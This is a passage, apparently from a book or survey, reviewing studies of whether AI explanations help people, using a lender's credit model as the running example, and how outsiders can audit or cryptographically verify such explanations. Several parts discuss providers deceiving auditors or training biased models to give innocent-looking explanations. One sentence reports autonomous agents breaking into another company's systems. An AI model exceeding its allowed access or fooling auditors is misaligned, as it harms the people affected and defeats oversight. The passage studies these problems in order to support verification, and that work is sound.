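In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose withholding a prediction when its explanation is poor and passing the case to a person. Their program, REX, learns to spot explanations that are unfaithful, unstable or implausible. On five datasets, the chance that it ranked a good explanation above a bad one ranged from 67% to 99%. The tests labelled the least stable 10% of explanations as bad, however stable they were in absolute terms. If a model uses cut-offs, an unstable explanation can still be correct for a borderline case. A lender using such a filter might therefore withhold explanations from the applicants who could most easily change the decision.

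## Measuring usefulness to people

Tests of faithfulness and stability don't involve the person who receives the explanation. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to measure whether people do a task better with it than without it.

Suppose the lender's loan officers make the final decision on each application after seeing the file, the model's advice to approve or deny, and a short explanation. The lender wants to know whether showing the explanations leads to better decisions.

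### Designing the study

The lender first has to name the user and the task. An explanation that helps an officer spot a debt belonging to someone else may be no use to a developer who needs to predict how the model will treat next month's applicants. The lender then randomly assigns officers to groups that review the same applications with different kinds of help:

| What officers see | What the group adds to the comparison |
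|---|---|
| The file only | How well officers do alone |
| The file and the advice | The effect of the advice |
| The file, the advice and a content-free explanation | The effect of having something to read |
| The file, the advice and the real explanation | The effect of what the explanation tells them |

A content-free explanation might read, "The model recommends denial after assessing this application." Without a group that sees this explanation, the lender can't tell whether the real explanation helped through its content or only reassured people, as empty reasons may have done in the photocopier study.

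Some of the model's advice in a study has to be wrong, and the researchers have to know which. If the model is always right, a loan officer's best strategy is to agree with it, and the most persuasive explanation will look like the most useful one. Identifying wrong advice is difficult in lending because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could use old loans with known outcomes, but those exclude everyone it turned down.

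The study should also score decisions, not satisfaction. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right. A is how often officers decide correctly when the model is right, and R is how often they decide correctly when it is wrong, which researchers call recovery. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = a \cdot A + (1-a) \cdot R$$

An explanation that makes officers more willing to follow the model in general will raise A and lower R. Whether the team gains overall depends on a, so results from a study in which the model was wrong 40% of the time may not hold for a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

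### Why ratings and proxy tasks can mislead

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as loan officers reviewing applications. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula and no people, and includes deletion curves and the other faithfulness metrics. The second and third levels are worth using only if their results predict what happens with real users. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains algorithmic agents to help researchers decide which explanations to test on people.

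In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on a simplified task predict results on a real one. Participants looked at photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

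In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the actual task, another 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: share preferring this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Actual task: share preferring this kind | 37% | 63% |
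| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. Those making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. For instance, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of photographs of fries makes that mistake easy to see. Assuming people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the lists would lead to better decisions overall only if the AI were right more than five times out of six. This estimate is uncertain because the lists' 3-point advantage when the AI was right could easily be due to chance.

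Buçinca and colleagues suggest that attention explains the difference. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer from it, but they can ignore the explanation when judging a meal. When the researchers asked 11 more people to do the actual task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention.

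People were more accurate with explanations on the actual task. They were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with advice only, and 74% with advice and explanations. But only 19 people saw advice without explanations, and the significance test treated each answer as independent, which overstates the certainty of the 6-point gain.

Opinions are still the easiest evidence of usefulness to collect. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to assess a tool that displays several explanations of the same model side by side. The specialists said it was useful for avoiding over-trust, though the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the tool's rules with its attributions. The second comment helps a designer improve the display, but testing whether the tool reduces over-trust would require showing people wrong predictions and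 counting how many they accept.

### Predicting what the model will do

For some users, predicting the model is the actual task. A developer has to anticipate how it will behave after release, and an officer may want to know which kinds of applicant it handles badly.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on two models. One model predicted whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation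 of its output for the original input.

The study design prevents several kinds of misleadingly high scores. The explained cases differ from the test cases, so an explanation can't reveal the answer. The researchers balanced cases where the model was right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer. Participants also had to make a prediction for every case, so a method that explains only a few cases can't look better than it is.

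The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
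| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed worthwhile improvements. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains may come from practice. Participants also had to remember what they had learned, because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates learning and testing to reduce that problem.

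Participants' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. For example, participants rated the combined explanations among the best, although those didn't clearly help on either dataset.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its complete formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

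People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they followed its good advice no more closely than other people did. The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model greatly overpriced them. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct those prices than people who saw none.

These formulas were perfectly faithful, and simple enough for ordinary people to read. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and people who saw a formula were then at essentially no disadvantage. Similarly, a lender that shows loan officers all the model's weights might make the model easier to predict but its mistakes harder to notice.

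### Whether the team beats its better member

A lender that pays officers to review a model's advice presumably hopes that officer and model together will do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. Comparing the team only with the unaided officer is too easy a test, because an officer who copied every recommendation from a better model would pass it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that the two together could plausibly do better than either alone (complementary performance). Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People working with the AI did outperform both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations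 made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the better of the two and to gain when the person was, possibly because a person who is better at the task is also better at recognising bad advice. Including the AI's explanations made no significant difference to team performance.

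An average across such different tasks doesn't settle whether a particular lender's explanations help, but it does mean that the lender needs its own evidence before claiming that an officer with explanations will catch the model's errors. The law may also require a lender to keep a person involved, and the practical question is then whether that person decides better with or without explanations.

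### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several measures of reliance that researchers use besides accuracy. The agreement fraction is how often people's final answers match the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people who first disagreed change to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves:

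$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If an officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the model estimates 30%, and she moves to 25%, the weight she gives the model's advice is 0.75. Researchers can use these measures to identify over-reliance only if they calculate them separately for good and bad advice, because she should move most of the way to a correct estimate.

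*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made that separation in two studies of students. Each group had 20 people, who were paid for every correct answer. One study used visual puzzles in which participants chose the missing panel of a grid from eight options, and the other used LSAT questions. The AI was right on six of the ten problems each person saw. Agreement is how often participants chose the AI's answer when it was right, and recovery is how often they answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

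| Task | Help given | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Advice and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Advice and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Advice and explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Advice and explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Advice and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

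On the puzzles, people recovered from errors more than twice as often when the AI gave a probability for each option as when it gave a written explanation. The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference between conditions and concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from errors. A later revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports p = .055 for recovery across conditions and no longer makes that claim. The original test seems to have counted an automated policy as an extra group, even though the policy reused the answers of people in the probability group.

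The two percentages amount to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80 opportunities. The groups also saw different puzzles, and one group's may have been easier to solve. Their advice came from different models too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a network built for such puzzles produced the probabilities. With eight options, someone can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one, so a recovery rate of 16.2% does not mean that people accepted the wrong advice the other 83.8% of the time.

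In the LSAT study, by contrast, both agreement and recovery were highest when participants saw explanations from the AI, ChatGPT-5. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than with advice alone, and well above the AI's own 60%. The study had no group working without the AI, so it can't establish that people did better with the AI than they would have alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and at least one of them is probably a mistake.

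Ratings matched performance better in these two studies than in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Of the forms of help they rated, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the one that produced the best accuracy, which was probabilities for the puzzles and the AI's explanations for the LSAT. But in a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation, yet their confidence rose only after the explanation. Ratings may therefore match performance in some settings, but researchers need performance data to know which ones.

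Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, included the content-free control that many designs lack. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the control group read a sentence that only restated the verdict and certainty. All participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. For each claim, they decided whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

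| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Content-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The differences in reliance could have been due to chance. People rated the real explanations as more helpful and opened fewer documents when they had them, but they used wrong verdicts about as often as the control group did. Some participants probably read the explanation instead of the documents, which saved them effort if their decisions really were just as good. Warren and colleagues think that access to the documents made up for the lack of an explanation. This is plausible, but they didn't include a group without the documents, so they couldn't measure how much the documents helped.

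### Clinicians with a biased model

Medicine provides a harder test, because the users are experts and a wrong answer can injure someone. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

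The AI's advice came from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps over the chest X-rays. In the biased cases, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

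| Help given | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. The confidence interval for this improvement ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

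The study used hypothetical patients. Clinicians at a bedside could order more tests or ask a colleague, but they would also be busier. The study also tested only one kind of explanation, and a sentence stating "the patient's age was the main reason" might have exposed the bias better than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But regulators and hospitals sometimes rely on explanations as a safeguard against exactly this sort of model, and in this trial the explanations provided very little protection.

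### When explanations make checking cheaper

The results look less contradictory if the value of an explanation depends on how much work it saves someone who wants to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

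A simplified version of the idea makes clear when an explanation should matter. Let q be an officer's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and L the loss if she accepts wrong advice. On average, a check that catches the error is worth qL to her. The explanation changes what she does only if

$$\text{cost of checking with the explanation} < qL < \text{cost of redoing the task}$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks 10% of the advice is wrong and considers a wrong decision as bad as losing an hour, so she will spend up to 6 minutes on a check. Reviewing a file from scratch takes 20 minutes, so without an explanation she accepts the advice. If the explanation names the entry that matters and she can verify it in 2 minutes, she will check. If the explanation takes 10 minutes to understand, she will ignore it. If the file is so simple that a full review takes 3 minutes, she would have reviewed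 it anyway, so the explanation can save her time but won't help her catch more errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. An explanation that marks the route makes the AI's answer easy to check, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but had less effect when they were hard to use. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar finding, that people engage with explanations selectively, depending on how difficult the task seems and how much the AI could help.

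In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld went further, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide whether to take an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They argue that describing the model's reasoning usually doesn't do this, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A loan officer, for example, can check whether a delinquency is on an applicant's file, but no explanation will let her check today whether the applicant will default in three years.

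Several other results fit this account. ChatGPT-5's LSAT explanations covered each of the four options in a sentence or two, so participants could compare each one with the passage. People have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes before they can check it. A heat map on an X-ray shows a doctor which areas the model was sensitive to, but not whether the patient has pneumonia. The note about unusual apartments showed people what to check, although it didn't explain the model.

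These interpretations were made after the results were known, though, and the LSAT and puzzle studies differed in several other ways. For example, the probabilities were informative for the puzzles, where the model often spread them across options, but on the LSAT ChatGPT-5 often stated a very high probability for a wrong answer. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took. Mazes also make it easy to reduce that effort, because anyone can recognise a correct route on sight.

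Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other sites, only 10–28% clicked. A lender could make its stated reasons easier to check by linking each one to the relevant entry in the credit file.

Designers can also make people think before showing them the advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that designs which prompt analytical thinking have reduced over-reliance, but have often been less usable and less satisfying. A lender that judged such a design by its officers' satisfaction might therefore abandon one that was reducing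 over-reliance.

### Telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

A user who could recognise an unfaithful explanation could at least disregard it. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied what 22 computer science students and 22 doctors based their trust on. Participants decided whether to recommend image classifiers for butterflies and chest X-rays. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The highlighted part was either relevant to the task or obviously irrelevant.

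People without knowledge of the subject tended to follow the faithfulness score, although not all of these results were statistically significant. People who knew the subject largely ignored the score and recommended or rejected a model based on whether the highlighted area made sense to them. Doctors did this with X-rays, and students did it with butterflies after the researchers taught them to tell males from females. The behavior therefore seems to come from knowledge of the subject rather than anything peculiar to doctors.

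The experts' reaction is a mistake, because a score of 0.05 means that the highlighted area reveals almost nothing about the model and shouldn't count for or against it. A doctor who ignores the score may recommend a model because the explanation happens to highlight a lung, even though the model relies on a hospital tag.

Han and colleagues used hypothetical models and told participants how faithful each explanation was, so their study tests whether people use information about faithfulness, not whether they can detect unfaithfulness unaided. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. Displaying a faithfulness score could help some users if it measures the right claim and they understand it, but experts may need training before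 they take it into account.

### When an unfaithful explanation helps

If an explanation helps by making the answer easier to check, it doesn't have to describe how the model reached that answer. A marked route through a maze is just as easy to follow if the AI found the exit another way and drew the route afterwards. In the LSAT study, for example, the expert explanations came from an earlier study, which had based them on a commercial preparation guide, so they could describe ChatGPT-5's reasoning only by coincidence. Recovery was still 36.2% with them, compared with 27.5% with advice alone, although that is a difference of only 7 answers out of 80.

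An explanation also has to be right about the subject. In *Don't be fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) studied 160 people who received AI advice. They found that even when the advice was correct, people given incorrect explanations picked up faulty reasoning from them and did worse at the task once they no longer had the AI.

Faithfulness matters more when the person is trying to learn about the model. Suppose the model penalises applicants with short credit histories and high utilisation too heavily, but its explanations always cite delinquencies. In a single case, the explanation may prompt an officer to check a delinquency, discover that it belongs to someone else and correctly approve the loan. After fifty such cases, she will conclude that the model gives delinquencies too much weight. She will then overrule it when it is right about delinquencies, and keep accepting its advice about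 the applicants it treats unfairly.

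## What an outsider can verify without access to the model

Most of the tests described so far need someone who can run the model. A lender's customers usually can't, and a regulator may not be able to either. But they can pool the decisions and explanations the lender has already issued and check whether they are consistent. If the lender told one applicant that it denies everyone with a short credit history, but gave a loan to another applicant with a short history, the first explanation was wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many records this kind of check needs.

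### Regions and rules

One approach treats an explanation as a region around the applicant's case plus a simple rule that should match the model's decisions throughout that region. Anchors, which are if-then rules, have exactly this form. In "we deny applicants with a short history and high utilisation", the region is everyone with both factors and the rule is "deny". LIME and gradient methods fit less neatly because their rule is a weighted sum that holds near the case, without stating how near.

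The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region where the rule is wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

Here f is the model, R is the region, g is the rule and x′ is a random case from the population. If all sixteen combinations of factors in the loan model are equally common, the rule above has a local loss of 25%, because the lender approves applicants who have H and U but neither D nor Q. Adding the delinquency to the rule shrinks its region from a quarter of all applicants to an eighth and reduces the local loss to zero.

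The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates how often the local loss reaches it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x}\bigl[\,L(x) \ge \gamma\,\bigr]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because an average couldn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The auditor receives n randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations. She can't choose the cases or ask the lender anything else.

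### How many records the auditor needs

The answer depends mainly on λ, the probability that a random case falls inside the smallest region. If λ is reasonably large, a simple procedure works. The auditor sets some of the cases aside and checks their explanations against the rest. Apart from constants and logarithms, she needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

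cases, where ε₂ is the error she allows in the estimated share and ε₁ is the relative leeway she allows in the threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a lower bound. With ε as the larger of the two tolerances, an auditor who has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

cases (c₀ and c₁ are constants) will get the estimate wrong at least a third of the time for *some* model and some set of explanations. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so halving the regions about doubles the number of records.

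One reason is obvious, since only cases inside a region can test its rule. But an auditor might hope that one or two cases from each of thousands of regions would add up to a decent estimate. The harder part of the proof rules this out, and a small invented example shows how. Two lenders each issue explanations for many equally large regions, with the errors scattered at random inside each region:

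| | Error rates, each in a third of the regions | Regions at or above a 15% threshold | One case contradicts its rule | Two cases from one region both contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 0%, 20%, 25% | two thirds | 15% | 3.4% |
| Lender B | 5%, 10%, 30% | one third | 15% | 3.4% |

Lender A has twice as many bad explanations, but an auditor with at most two cases per region will see the same patterns from both lenders, however many regions she covers. A third case from the same region would start to separate them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct longer lists of error rates that an auditor can't tell apart until she has on the order of 1/ε cases from a single region. If she has fewer cases than their lower bound, she very probably won't have that many from any region.

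Suppose a lender's model uses 30 independent features, with applicants spread evenly over the range of each, and every explanation's region covers half of each range. A random applicant falls inside a given region with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. If a million customers pool their records, fewer than 1,000 of their explanations will have another customer in the region, and most likely none will have two. Finding 100 other customers in one explanation's region would take about 107 billion records.

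Real features are correlated, so regions around typical applicants usually contain more records than this. If an anchor restricts only two of the 30 features, its region could also contain a quarter of all applicants. For the rule about H and U, about 250 of 1,000 pooled records would fall in the region, enough to estimate the rule's 25% error rate to within about 5 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that people can audit anchors for tables with few features.

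They are more pessimistic about gradient methods. They prove that accuracy and coverage conflict for an artificial dataset of three nested spheres, where the middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule within a ball either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 30, that is about one case in 69 trillion. They expect explanations of photographs to cover similarly little data, but they infer this from published examples rather than measurements.

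*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result with a theory that applies directly to anchors. It shows that when there are many small, separate regions, estimating the average decision within each case's region takes a large number of records or is impossible. In some of its examples, no fixed number of records is enough even for someone who knows the whole model, because a rule's error rate also depends on which applicants exist. A lender that published its model but nothing about its customers could therefore leave outsiders unable to verify a rule's error rate.

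### Whether a correct explanation tells an outsider anything

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask how much a correct explanation reveals about a model. They start with the set of models that an outsider considers possible. Once she learns the output for one case, only the models that give that output remain. The explanation then narrows the set to models that would have produced the same explanation or, if the method allows several explanations, to models for which this one is valid.

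Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

The Rademacher complexity of a set of models 𝓕 measures how well models in the set can match random labels, where each of n random cases x gets a label σ of +1 or −1 by coin toss. If the set can match any labels, its complexity is high, and an outsider who knows only that the model belongs to the set can't predict much. The definition of an explanation excludes reasons that someone invented without looking at the model. It also excludes "we denied your application because the model's output was a denial", which is perfectly faithful but useless.

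Several standard methods fail when the model could be very complex:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A limit on the gradient's size and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on the tree's depth |
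| Anchor without exceptions | | Informative even for trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual (some case with a different outcome) | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A known limit on depth, or on steepness if the provider also gives the score |
| Strong counterfactual (the nearest such case) | | Informative even for trees of any depth and any continuous function |

The argument about gradients is that someone can bend a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant's case to give it any gradient there, without changing its output for the other sampled cases. SHAP values depend on much more of the model, but still only on its average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep all of these outputs the same and still match any labels on a random sample of other cases.

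Günther and colleagues extend the result to models that add up a separate effect for each feature. SHAP is accurate for such models, but its values still aren't informative if each effect can be arbitrarily jagged. A faithful explanation can therefore give an outsider almost no information about the next applicant.

The provider can also add information to the explanation. If the provider guarantees that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case, the gradient becomes informative for any differentiable model whose steepness has a known limit. Exception-free anchors and strong counterfactuals are also informative because they describe the model's decisions over a whole region. In practice, counterfactual software supplies weak counterfactuals, because it searches for a nearby case with a different outcome and doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

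Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current methods unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is too strong for counterfactuals. "We would have approved you at 79% utilisation" is a weak counterfactual that reveals the model's output for only one other case, but that may be the case the applicant cares about. The conclusion applies better to a regulator who wants to infer from one applicant's explanation how the lender treats similar people. Their definition also classes explanations only as informative or not. Any limit on how fast the gradient changes makes gradients informative, even a limit so loose that the explanation reveals hardly anything.

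Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave out Shapley methods because it isn't clear what region or rule a list of Shapley values describes. Günther and colleagues include SHAP, but they assume that the provider calculates every explanation exactly and honestly. Neither result shows that lenders' explanations are usually false, and both concern models that are among the most difficult an outsider must allow for. A regulator who knew that a lender used a shallow decision tree would be in a much better position to check its explanations.

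### What more access would prove, and its cost

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish each region and its error rate | A definite claim, which customers can check if the region is large | Whether the figure is true for a small region | Reveals part of the model's behaviour |
| Let an auditor query the model | The error rate in a region of any size | Whether customers get the same model | Helps others copy the model |
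| Give an appointed auditor full access | How the model and the explanation method work | Whether the provider changes them later | Exposes trade secrets and personal data |
| Supply a cryptographic proof | That the provider ran a stated method on a fixed model | Whether the method is faithful | Computing time for every explanation |

Publishing a region commits the lender to a claim that can turn out to be wrong, but a company that might mislead people about its reasons might also publish a false error rate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check claimed statistics with fewer model runs per audit. The parties publicly select a sample, the model's owner runs the model on all of it once, and each later auditor reruns only a small part. For a tolerance g, the sample size grows as 1/g², but the number of reruns per audit grows only as 1/g. At g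 = 0.01, that is 10,000 cases and 100 reruns per audit, ignoring constant factors.

With query access, the auditor can make up applicants inside a region instead of waiting for real ones to fall into it, which removes the main obstacle in the lower bound. About 400 made-up applicants are enough to estimate an error rate to within 5 percentage points, whether the region holds a quarter of all applicants or one in a billion. The estimate depends on how realistic they are, since a rule may hold for realistic files and fail for impossible ones. The lender could also answer her queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers.

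Full access helps auditors detect that kind of deception. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the network's internal activity was decisive for detecting this, and the early layers helped most. For estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access. The simulated auditor learned from labelled examples of manipulation, which a real auditor may not have.

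Companies resist giving access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even query access to copy a model or extract its training data. Appointed investigators may also have limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

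### Proving that the provider followed the procedure

Cryptography lets a lender prove some things about a model without showing it to anyone. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME. It works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It also fixes or publishes LIME's settings.
2. The applicant submits her case with a random number. The system combines this with a random number the lender has already committed to, so neither side can steer LIME's choice of altered copies.
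3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof covers the final fit and the model's output for every altered copy. To save time, the system checks that the lender's solution to LIME's fitting problem is close enough to the best possible one, rather than solving the problem again inside the proof.

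With 300 altered copies, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for the nearest change of decision, then explains the model there, took nearly 5 minutes. The models were tiny, either networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six decision trees, and the datasets had 14 to 23 features. These times are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a large language model would need.

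The proof stops a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient answer. It doesn't make LIME faithful. LIME's top reasons for the loan applicant depend on its settings, and the lender could prove that it computed the list correctly with any settings. Committing to the settings prevents the lender from changing them between applicants, but it can still pick the most convenient ones before it commits. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would still pass.

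A lender could instead prove a statement about the model's behaviour. Yadav and colleagues mention proofs that the decision never changes within some radius of each input. Günther and colleagues found this kind of regional guarantee informative. Such a proof wouldn't identify the reasons for a denial, and the radius would be zero for an applicant right at a cut-off.

Cryptographic proofs may be most useful alongside an appointed auditor. The auditor could test the committed model and its explanation settings for faithfulness once, and each applicant could then use the proofs to verify that the lender had used the tested version. The lender would need a new audit whenever it retrained the model.

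## Notices of credit denial, tested for all three properties

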